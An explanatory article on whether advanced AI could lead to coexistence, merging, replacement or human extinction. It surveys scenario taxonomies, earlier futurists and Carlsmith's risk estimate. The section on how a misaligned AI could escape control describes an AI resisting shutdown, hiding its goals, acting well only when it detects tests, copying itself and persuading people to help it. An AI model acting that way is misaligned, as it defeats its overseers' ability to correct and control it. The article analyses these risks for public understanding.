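# Will AI end humanity or begin something new? Survival, merging, replacement and extinction

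## What outcomes are people arguing about?

Several companies are openly trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human intelligence, and people disagree about what would happen to humanity if one succeeded. Some expect people and machines to live side by side. Others expect people to merge with machines, AI to take humanity's place, or everyone to die. The debate is harder to follow because writers use the same words for different outcomes. "Replacement", for instance, can mean that AI takes people's jobs or that humans go extinct.

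### Superintelligence and alignment

Superintelligence is a machine intelligence that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that roughly matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Neither term has an agreed threshold. In *Superintelligence survey*, the cosmologist Max Tegmark (2017) describes superintelligence as general intelligence far beyond human level. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), some experts expect a machine that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity. The difference matters for forecasts because large organisations of people might still check and outplan a machine that was only cleverer than any one scientist, but it is hard to see who could check a machine that was cleverer than everyone together.

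Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend. Developers train a modern AI on examples and feedback rather than writing out its goals, and then test how it behaves. Good behaviour in the tests does not prove that the system will pursue the intended goal in new situations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a well-known illustration in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* retells. People ask an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the pattern of the prime numbers, and the AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to gain more power for the task. The request did not forbid this because the people took for granted that the AI would leave the solar system intact.

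An AI can be aligned without being under human control. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, argued in November 2026 that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it is far beyond their understanding (The Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Turns 4*, 2026). Such a system might run the world well and still leave people no way to overrule it. Conversely, people might keep control of a powerful AI and do terrible things with it.

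For decades these questions occupied mainly philosophers, futurists and a small circle of researchers. In September 2026 they reached local American television, when Brown's *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* (2026) reported that people inside the industry think AI could exterminate humanity within the decade. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Two independent groups declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026). On 22 November, El Cronista (2026) reports, the entrepreneur Elon Musk wrote that undeniable superintelligence had arrived and welcomed the world to the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses human capabilities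 and speeds up technological development. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours, and that no robot came close to an 8-year-old (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). On the definition given above, LeCun has the stronger case, since one proof, however hard, does not show superiority in almost every field. But his examples are mostly physical, and an AI could plausibly take power from people, or harm them, without being able to drive. With the definition still unsettled, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (OhmyNews, *인류 지능 넘어선 AI, 우리는 '사육장의 소' 신세 될까*, 2026), and on 30 November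 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

### Five outcomes and three questions

Most of the outcomes can be told apart by whether biological humans are alive, who decides the future, and what, if anything, comes after us.

In the coexistence outcome, biological humans survive alongside advanced AI and keep a real say over their future.

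Disempowerment means that people are alive but have permanently lost the ability to steer their collective future. AI may have seized that ability, or people may have gradually handed it over.

Merging means that people join with AI through implants, enhancement or uploading (copying or transferring a person's mind from the brain to a computer). If the change goes far enough, the result is a posthuman, a being descended from or made out of humans but too different to count as biologically human.

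Replacement: AI takes humanity's place as the being that shapes the future, with or without violence.

Human extinction: no biological human remains alive, whatever else exists afterwards.

These definitions are based on different criteria, so one future can fit two or three of them. Extinction depends only on whether any humans are alive, while replacement depends on who makes decisions and what comes next, whether or not humans survive. If AI systems run the world and keep people in comfortable reserves, they have replaced and disempowered humanity without killing anyone. If the same systems kill everyone, the result is both replacement and extinction. A nuclear war that kills everyone before anyone builds a superintelligence is extinction without replacement.

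Merging is the least stable of the five outcomes. A person with a memory implant is still a biological human, and a world of such people could be a form of coexistence. But if the machine part of each person grows until it does nearly all the thinking, AI eventually shapes the future and the human part has little influence, which looks much more like replacement. If everyone uploads, humanity is extinct under the definition above once the last biological body dies, even if every upload remembers a human childhood. Whether posthumans count as survivors is a separate dispute.

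Even the question about living humans has awkward cases. Amadori and colleagues quote one from *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In it, an AI keeps bioengineered creatures in office-like rooms, where they read about what is going on and excitedly approve of it. The creatures are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They are alive and biological, but most people would presumably deny that humanity had survived in them.

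The wider term "existential catastrophe" covers any event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential for a good future, so it can include disempowerment even if nobody dies.

### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The best-known catalogue of such futures is in Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), which describes twelve. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) condenses each into a line or two for the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded. Conn's summaries suggest the following answers to the three questions. "Cyborgs" are people with machine parts.

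| Scenario | Are biological humans alive? | Who decides the future? | What comes after us, or beside us? | Nearest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Yes | Nobody alone; property rights keep the peace | Cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences beside us | Coexistence, with merging for some |
| Benevolent dictator | Yes | AI, openly | A ruling AI beside us | Disempowerment, mostly welcome |
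| Egalitarian utopia | Yes | Humans, cyborgs and uploads | Cyborgs and uploads beside us | Coexistence, with merging for some |
| Gatekeeper | Yes | People, except that AI blocks any further superintelligence | Cyborgs and slightly subhuman robots beside us | Unclear |
| Protector god | Yes | AI, in hiding | A hidden AI beside us | Unclear |
| Enslaved god | Yes | Whoever controls the AI | A confined AI beside us | Unclear |
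| Conquerors | No | AI | AI | Replacement with extinction |
| Descendants | No | AI | AI, which people regard as worthy heirs | Replacement with extinction |
| Zookeeper | Some | AI | AI, with a few captive humans | Replacement with disempowerment |
| 1984 | Yes | A human surveillance state | Nothing new | Unclear |
| Reversion | Yes | People, without modern technology | Nothing new | None of the five |
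| Self-destruction | No | Nobody | Nothing | Extinction without replacement |

Biological humans survive in nine of the twelve imagined futures, but people in general clearly keep control of their own future only in Egalitarian utopia and Reversion. Neither has a superintelligence. In Reversion, people give up modern technology altogether. In Egalitarian utopia, nobody has an incentive to build a superintelligence, according to a summary of the book by the website Innovation Vista. The twelve futures can't be used to forecast what will happen, but they show many ways humans could survive without being in control, and much of the argument about AI is about such outcomes.

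Protector god is probably the hardest scenario to classify. Its nearly all-powerful AI makes people happier by stepping in only in ways that preserve their feeling of control, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. If a "real say" means that people's choices usually take effect, this is coexistence. If it means that people could overrule the AI when it mattered, this is disempowerment that nobody notices. The second reading seems better, because people are not in control if their feeling of control depends on the AI's continued restraint. But someone who cares mainly about how people experience their lives could reasonably accept the first.

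Gatekeeper raises the same problem in a narrower form. Its AI prevents the creation of another superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as it can. People run their own affairs, but they can never reverse that one decision, and technological progress stalls for good. In Enslaved god, humans confine the superintelligence, and whether its technology and wealth do good or harm depends on the people who control it. They coexist with it on very good terms, but everybody else might be disempowered by them. In 1984, people are also disempowered by other people, through a surveillance state that bans certain AI research instead of using a superintelligence. In Libertarian utopia, property rights protect humans only for as long as much more capable neighbours choose to respect them.

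Innovation Vista sorts the scenarios differently, putting Benevolent dictator, Zookeeper and Protector god under peaceful coexistence on the ground that a friendly AI lets humans live. That fits the everyday meaning of "coexistence", but Conn describes the zookeeper's humans as lamenting their fate. A category that includes both them and the citizens of a free society hides what people most want to know about these outcomes, which is what life would be like for humans.

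### Three doctrines

Amadori and colleagues collected public statements by experts and sorted them into three "doctrines", rather than imagining futures themselves. Two of the four writers list addresses at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and two at Conjecture, an AI company. They quote their sources at length, but they have a position of their own, and their paper closes with a call for international coordination to curb the risks.

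The dominance doctrine holds that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. On this view, once AI systems can do most AI research, each advance speeds up the next and even a small lead keeps growing. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and defences that cheaply neutralise its rivals, perhaps including their nuclear deterrents, and after that nobody can dislodge it. The doctrine assumes that the leader can control its own superintelligence.

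People who hold the extinction doctrine largely agree that progress will be fast and AI enormously powerful, but they reject that assumption. They expect humanity to lose control before anyone has solved alignment, resulting in extinction or permanent disempowerment. Amadori and colleagues concede that the label is not strictly accurate, because the doctrine includes futures in which civilisation collapses or people live on in subjugation. An expert who fits the doctrine therefore does not necessarily expect everyone to die. They defend the label by arguing that extinction is the most common prediction in this camp and that the alternatives are about as grave and irreversible.

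The replacement doctrine has the name most likely to mislead. It refers to AI taking over some or most of the tasks that people now do at work, and doing them faster and more cheaply. Its adherents disagree about unemployment and inequality, but agree that AI will not cause human extinction, that separate states will persist, and that people will still take part in the economy, if only as owners and consumers. This is close to the opposite of replacement as defined above, where AI takes over humanity's role in shaping the future.

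The two classifications only partly match. Under Dominance, a small group of humans decides, which makes it similar to Enslaved god. Neither merging nor the view that AI successors might be welcome has its own doctrine, perhaps because Amadori and colleagues were mainly interested in national and global security. Individual experts are even harder to classify. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic appear under replacement because of essays about a prosperous automated economy, but both also signed the 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge across the categories.

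### What will happen, and would it be good?

People who call superintelligence the end of humanity or a new beginning are predicting what will happen and also judging it. In both the Conquerors and Descendants scenarios, no biological humans are alive, AI decides the future, and AI succeeds humanity. But in Conquerors the AI gets rid of humans, while in Descendants it gives them a graceful exit and they view it with something like a parent's pride. Two people could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether Descendants is a tragedy.

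Tegmark's survey, which 14,866 people had answered when he published the results, has separate questions about what people expect and what they want. One is when AI will outperform humans, and others are whether people want superintelligence and what sort of future they would choose. People who think replacement is likely may dread it or welcome it. Welcoming it is successionism, the view that replacement by sufficiently worthy AI would be acceptable or good. Someone can also find the prospect attractive and doubt that it will happen. Evidence about the pace of AI progress or the success of alignment can help predict whether humans will be replaced, but it cannot settle whether a universe of contented machines would make up for the absence of people.

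Someone's enthusiasm for AI also doesn't show which outcome they expect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years, and also listed losing control of AI systems among its serious risks.

The two disputes affect each other in practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and argued that the risk depends heavily on what developers and governments choose to do. If he is right, forecasters also have to predict what people want. Altman told the New York Times in November 2026 that control could pass to AI by accident or by design (reported in EconoTimes, *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance*, 2026). Carelessness is enough to cause an accident, but nobody with the power to hand over control would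 do so deliberately unless they thought it was a good idea, or at least acceptable.

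## What did earlier futurists predict?

People were arguing about mechanical successors to humanity long before anyone built an electronic computer. Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, raised the idea in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in June 1863 in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* was less than four years old, and Butler applied it to watches and steam engines. He argued that machines had descended from the lever much as animals had descended from simpler ancestors, with usefulness to people playing the role that natural selection plays among living things. He predicted that as people gave machines more and more power to regulate themselves, the machines would acquire an equivalent of intellect and eventually rule the earth.

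Butler expected humans to survive this, though replaced and disempowered. They would be to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably live better than before, because the machines would depend on them for repairs and reproduction. That dependence would protect people only until machines could reproduce without help, which Butler thought people would be eager to bring about. In the last paragraphs, he calls for people to destroy every machine at once, and adds that if they can't, they are already slaves. He was at least half joking, so the letter is poor evidence of what he believed, but later writers were serious when they drew similarly opposite conclusions from a single forecast.

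In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the Cambridge scientist J. D. Bernal proposed a different kind of successor: humans with mechanised bodies. He argued that colonising space and mechanising the body would go together, since a body that needed little oxygen would cope better away from Earth. The result would be "virtually a new species or several new species", and he gave this or something like it about an even chance. These are posthumans in the sense used here, and in Bernal's scheme they could replace biological humanity without conquering it.

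### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage (quoted in Muehlhauser (2012), *AI Risk & Opportunity*). I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, explained how this could happen quickly. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, a task now known as the alignment problem.

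The fuller argument appeared six years later, in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and the "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.
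5. People would never need to invent anything again, provided that the first machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The argument begins with a machine that already outdoes everyone, so Good also had to explain how one could be built. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat quotes Good's reply that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. But doubling the budget would not necessarily produce such a large gain in ability.

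Step 4 also doesn't establish that an explosion would follow, because a better machine might be only slightly better. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the total gain could never exceed twice the first improvement (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). An explosion needs the gains to hold up or grow. Good's definition also compares the machine with any single person, but whole industries design computers. A machine better than the best engineer might still achieve less than ten thousand engineers, although its owners could run many copies of it. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument only makes one plausible.

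Barrat points out that people who quote Good usually leave out the condition in step 5, and without it the argument becomes a promise of a machine that does all our inventing for us. The condition requires the machine to supply the method for its own control, so people have to trust its instructions before they have any independent way to check them. A machine with the wrong aims could give bad instructions. The 1959 remark about aims is therefore important, because the machine must have good intentions before people rely on it for that method.

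Good opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat found among Good's papers, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". He had not retracted his prediction of an intelligence explosion, but he thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and that people were behaving like lemmings.

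### Vinge's deadline and Warwick's warning

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He named four ways it could happen: computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could "wake up" together with their users, people could become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists could improve the human brain. After this point, which he called the Singularity, he expected progress to be so fast that existing ways of predicting the future would be useless.

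Vinge thought Good had avoided the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also rejected the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler's suggestion that people could lock it up. A prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers would have the equivalent of more than 2,700 years in each of their days to devise "helpful advice" that leads to escape. That speed gives the prisoner plenty of time but doesn't guarantee escape, since the jailers could run the machine slowly or switch it off between answers. But Vinge also argued that restrictions tight enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, and that competitors would favour the more dangerous version. For the same reason, he expected a ban only to ensure that somebody else built the machine first.

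Vinge counted physical extinction as one possible result and perhaps not the scariest, since a superhuman mind might keep human-like minds as components for menial work. In his best case, humans would become their own successors and treat anyone who stayed unaltered kindly. Even then, he concluded, minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves would be too strange to judge by ordinary ideas of good and evil, and he largely declined to say whether the future he forecast would be good or bad.

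In *March of the Machines* (1997), Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, argued more bluntly that humans dominate the earth because of their intelligence, so more intelligent machines would dominate humans. The book imagined such a world in 2050. Warwick built robots professionally, which made him harder to dismiss as a nervous outsider. He later had electronics implanted in his own body, a practical step towards merging with machines.

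### Joy's alarm and Kurzweil's reply

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, met the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998. Kurzweil welcomed the prospect that people would become robots or fuse with them. Joy had always considered such ideas science fiction, but he respected Kurzweil's record and came to accept that the technology was feasible. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) reasoned that computing power could keep doubling every eighteen months for another thirty years. After those twenty doublings, factories in 2030 would produce machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. An intelligent robot then seemed possible, and a robot species only a small step further.

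Joy feared self-replication most. An engineered germ, a molecular machine or a robot might make copies of itself, while a bomb explodes only once. He thought small groups could build such things with knowledge alone, without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons need. His concerns about robots drew on Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who regarded intelligent machines as humanity's rightful descendants. Moravec thought that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until biological humans could no longer afford to live. He thought taxes on the robots might delay this, perhaps for a long time. Joy also saw some merit in an argument by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones,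 until switching them off would amount to suicide.

Joy proposed "relinquishment", meaning an end to the pursuit of the most dangerous kinds of knowledge. His model was the renunciation of biological weapons, which the United States had given up unilaterally before most countries agreed to a ban in 1972.

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, accepted nearly all of the forecast. He shared Joy's concerns and said he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought the technology was impossible. If anything, he expected faster change. He estimated that the rate of fundamental technological change doubled every decade, so the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. The figure works if the first decade runs at twice that pace and the pace then doubles each decade: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. It also assumes that a single number can measure progress,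 which is debatable.

But Kurzweil opposed giving up whole fields of technology, because that would deny treatment to people with cancer and other diseases. He added that nanotechnology could hardly be shut down as a separate field, since every branch of engineering was making its products smaller. He argued that a ban would drive the work underground and leave it to the least responsible people. He preferred regulation, technical defences and narrow prohibitions, such as one on machines that can replicate in the natural environment. He was encouraged by the precedent of computer viruses, which he estimated did damage worth less than 0.1 per cent of the benefits of computers and networks.

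Both precedents are weaker than Joy and Kurzweil hoped. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, much as Kurzweil said would happen. But his own example is a threat that people could repeatedly fail to stop and learn from, whereas the first escape of a lethal replicator might leave no survivors. He expected people to defend themselves far more intensely against something lethal, which is plausible for germs and perhaps for tiny machines. That does little to answer Joy's worry about robots, because the robots would be cleverer than the people defending against them. Kurzweil asks whether such robots would stay friendly but then returns to nanotechnology, so his reply weakens Joy's warning about superintelligence less than it weakens Joy's remedy.

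Joy and Kurzweil may not have disagreed much about the odds of human survival. According to Joy, Kurzweil gave humanity "a better than even chance of making it through", while the philosopher John Leslie put the risk of human extinction at 30 per cent or more. Those estimates are compatible, although Kurzweil called himself an optimist. The two men disagreed more about what people could do. Joy believed people could still stop developing these technologies, and Kurzweil thought that broad attempts to stop would fail and sacrifice too much. *Promise and Peril of the 21st Century* (Kurzweil Library, 2003) reproduces remarks in which he said the technologies "cannot be stopped". Vinge and, in his later years, Good also thought competition made the outcome unavoidable, but they found that much less comforting. When Joy described over dinner how humans and robots would merge, the computer designer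 Danny Hillis replied that it would happen gradually and people would get used to it.

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, doubted that people would settle such a disagreement peacefully. In *The Artilect War* (2005) he forecast that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", godlike machines vastly more intelligent than any person. "Cosmists" would want to build them even at the risk of human extinction, and "Terrans" would be willing to kill to prevent it. He expected the resulting war to kill billions later this century. Butler had joked about a war on machines, but de Garis predicted a war between people, which could come before any artilect exists.

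### Which dated predictions have come true?

Some of these writers gave dates for their predictions. The table leaves out Warwick's prediction for 2050 because it is about who will rule, and 2050 is still a long way off.

| Forecaster | What would happen | When | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Wrong |
| Moravec, cited by Vinge | Hardware as powerful as a human brain | 10–40 years from 1992 | Depends on the estimate of the brain |
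| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Still open |
| Joy, 2000 | Molecular electronics matures and becomes enormously lucrative | By about 2010 | Wrong |
| Joy, 2000 | The breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things molecule by molecule | Within 20 years, "quite likely" | Wrong |
| Joy, 2000 | Computing power sufficient for an intelligent robot | By 2030 | Still open |
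| Kurzweil, 2000 | Self-replicating nanotechnology | At least 10 years away, probably over 20 | Right so far |

Kurzweil's row makes his record look a little better than it is, because he predicted only a minimum wait for something nobody has built yet. His best-known date, 2029, is still ahead. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by then a computer would pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation.

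Moravec's forecast is hard to score because people disagree about how much computing a brain does. Vinge reports that most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted Moravec's range, but one minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, and another thought they might be short by a factor of ten billion. Supercomputers passed the lower estimate in the 2000s. Matching the brain's hardware doesn't guarantee matching its abilities, though, and Vinge warned that the software would probably take longer.

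Vinge predicted that superintelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005. Musk dates its arrival to November 2026, which would make Vinge's prediction correct, but on the stricter definition given earlier, the prediction remains open. Vinge claimed that in 1993 a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. A standard loose enough to count that as superintelligence would make his prediction worthless, because the event would have happened before he predicted it. He also suggested that the human era might end within a month or two of superintelligence arriving, so if Musk is right about the date, that claim will soon be tested.

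These are all predictions about what machines can do. Others concern what happens to people. Butler predicted that humans would be domesticated, Moravec that they would be priced out, and de Garis that many would die in a war. All three predictions depend on machines that, on the stricter definition, nobody has built, so humanity's survival to 2026 is not evidence for or against them. A correct forecast about machines is also little reason to trust the same writer's forecast about people. In 1965 Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably use vast artificial neural circuitry. He was far too early about the date but right about the engineering, since artificial neural networks underlie today's leading AI systems. His forecast for humanity, however, changed from survival in 1965 to extinction in 1998.

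## How could AI cause human extinction?

By 1998 Good suspected that machines would take over and that humanity would die out. Those are separate events, and an argument for extinction has to explain both. The most common argument rests on misalignment. It doesn't require the AI to be conscious or to hate anyone, and it runs as follows:

1. People build AI systems that outperform them at activities that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion.
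2. The systems end up with goals that differ from what people intended.
3. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help to achieve most goals, so the systems do both.
4. People cannot stop them.
5. People die, either because they are an obstacle or because the systems use up or destroy something that people need to live.

If any one of these steps fails, humanity survives this particular danger.

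### How a misaligned AI could escape control

AI companies are already attempting the first step, and competition makes it hard for any of them to stop. Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he thought it would happen without him, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Governments face the same pressure. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a contest between the United States and China would encourage both to neglect safety. Arms races have always carried the risks of losing and of starting a war, and they think this one adds the risk that humanity loses control to the machines.

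The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, doubts that AI will get so far. He accepts that many of AI's recent mathematical results are correct, but points out that existing systems improve themselves only in limited ways. AlphaZero, for example, learned chess and Go by playing against itself, but within a framework that people had designed. He compares self-improving AI with the attempt to make living cells from ordinary chemicals. Chemists have produced many of the components but have never got them to sustain one another. This is a sound objection to Good's intelligence explosion. It is less effective against step 1, which requires machines to outperform people but not to have designed themselves.

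Step 2, a failure of alignment, can happen because systems with quite different goals can do equally well in training. Natural selection is a discouraging precedent, since it favoured humans who left many descendants, yet many people use contraception to have fewer children. Testing should reveal some bad goals, but it is becoming less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A system with the wrong goals could therefore behave well whenever it recognised a test.

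Even a very intelligent machine might not work out for itself what it ought to want. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) gives the example of a program built to lose at chess. Making the program more intelligent makes it better at losing, but it never discovers that it should be trying to win.

Philosophers call step 3 instrumental convergence, because systems with different final goals would benefit from many of the same means. An AI trying to cure a disease and one trying to corner the copper market could both do more with extra money and computers, and neither could do anything after being shut down. The incentive to acquire resources and avoid shutdown is strongest when a goal is open-ended and the system plans far ahead. It is much weaker for a system that sorts one batch of invoices and then stops. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential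 Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) treats misaligned goals and power-seeking as separate claims, since a system could have misaligned goals without seeking power.

Step 4 is where AI differs most from other dangerous technologies. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, Carlsmith writes, but it isn't trying to spread. A capable AI could try to spread by hiding what it was doing, copying itself onto other computers, and paying or persuading people to help it. Greater intelligence makes step 4 plausible but doesn't guarantee it. People often argue that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, but Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice and have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also didn't design humans, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build and use other AI to watch them.

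An AI that had escaped control would kill people only if it had a reason to, or at least no reason to spare them. It might kill them to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. Alternatively, its industries might take over the land, energy and atmosphere that people depend on. Human farming and building have driven many species extinct this way, mostly unintentionally.

### The strongest version

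Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI accept all five steps with great confidence. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with techniques like today's, every person on Earth will die. They want governments to prevent this, and MIRI has proposed a treaty under which countries would agree not to build superintelligence and would help stop others from building it.

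*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the book's argument into four claims that must all be true for it to hold. One is that current techniques can reach superintelligence, because capability grows with computing power and data and no barrier prevents it. Another is that the disaster is irreversible, because nobody can learn from an extinction and try again, and because a misaligned system would conceal its goals until people had lost control.

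Yudkowsky and Soares are so confident of extinction mainly because they think humanity could not recover from a first serious failure. Engineers made aircraft safe by investigating crashes and fixing the causes. They could not do this with a superintelligence if the first serious failure killed them. They could practise on weaker systems, but the lessons might not carry over to one strong enough to overpower humanity, and a system that knew it was weak would have a reason to behave until its position improved. This is a good argument for expecting the first attempt to be dangerous, but it doesn't show that the attempt will almost certainly fail, because the lessons from weaker systems might carry over.

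El Louadi (2025) objected in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that nobody had yet observed sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment that resisted all attempts to fix it. The point about self-improvement is already weaker. Rendall and colleagues think that AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering at AI companies that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle may have begun, although that falls well short of machines improving themselves without people. The absence of lethal misalignment is also weak evidence, because Yudkowsky and Soares predict death from a superintelligence, not from the systems of 2025. But their prediction is very hard to test in advance, so readers have to judge it almost entirely by its reasoning.

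### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify a version of the argument. He considered AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand reasonably well what they would gain by having power over people, and outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power. He split the argument into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

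The third column of the table shows the product of the probabilities up to and including each row. The last column shows what the final probability would be if the premise in that row were certain and the other five kept Carlsmith's figures.

| Premise | Carlsmith's figure | Product so far | Final answer if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
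| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power, causing damage of more than $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
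| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

The calculation is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, which Carlsmith gave as about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent.

The answer is a product, so doubling the probability of any premise doubles the result. Someone who thinks alignment is harder than Carlsmith did and puts premise 3 at 80 per cent gets 10.3 per cent, while someone who thinks it is fairly easy and puts premise 3 at 10 per cent gets 1.3 per cent. Raising premises 3 and 5 could increase the answer most, because Carlsmith gave them the lowest probabilities. Recent AI progress bears mainly on premises 1 and 2, and treating both as certain raises the total only to 9.9 per cent. To reach a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe with six equally likely premises, a person would need to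 give each of them more than 98 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares must therefore be nearly certain that alignment and every later safeguard will fail, as well as expecting fast progress, to reach their conclusion.

Carlsmith was uncertain about premise 3 partly because he was unsure what alignment would have to achieve. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any circumstances, but a system only has to behave safely in the circumstances it actually meets. Developers can limit its abilities, monitor it and keep it away from some situations, and they would also be looking for deception. However, a company might knowingly take the risk of deploying an unsafe system if it were profitable, especially if competitors were doing the same.

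Carlsmith's answer covers catastrophes that people could survive, since premise 5 is about disempowerment and premise 6 judges how bad that would be. Estimating the chance of extinction requires a seventh premise, that the systems also kill everyone. If, for illustration, that happened in half of these catastrophes, his original figure would imply a 2.6 per cent chance of extinction. Any share below 100 per cent would make extinction less likely than the catastrophe itself.

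Several critics think that multiplying the probabilities of separate steps makes the danger look too small. People hesitate to call any single step nearly certain, so splitting an argument into more steps tends to lower the product. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* adds that Carlsmith asks how the world might fall into catastrophe, when he could have asked how it might reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. On that framing, safety would require several successes in a row. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that the report's estimate implied about 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster would happen by 2070.

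Carlsmith discusses how splitting an argument into many steps can make the final probability too low, but he also gives reasons his estimate might be too high. Detailed stories about the distant future are usually wrong, and most of the people he discussed this one with were already worried about it. He also calls his figures unstable. They are most useful for locating a disagreement, because two people with very different totals can compare their six numbers and see which premise they disagree on.

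### Why killing everyone is harder than causing collapse

A catastrophe could destroy every government and kill most people without ending the species. *Extinction of the human species* notes that to cause extinction, an event would have to kill almost everyone across a wide range of environments and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. People would also have to fail in their attempts to understand and resist the threat.

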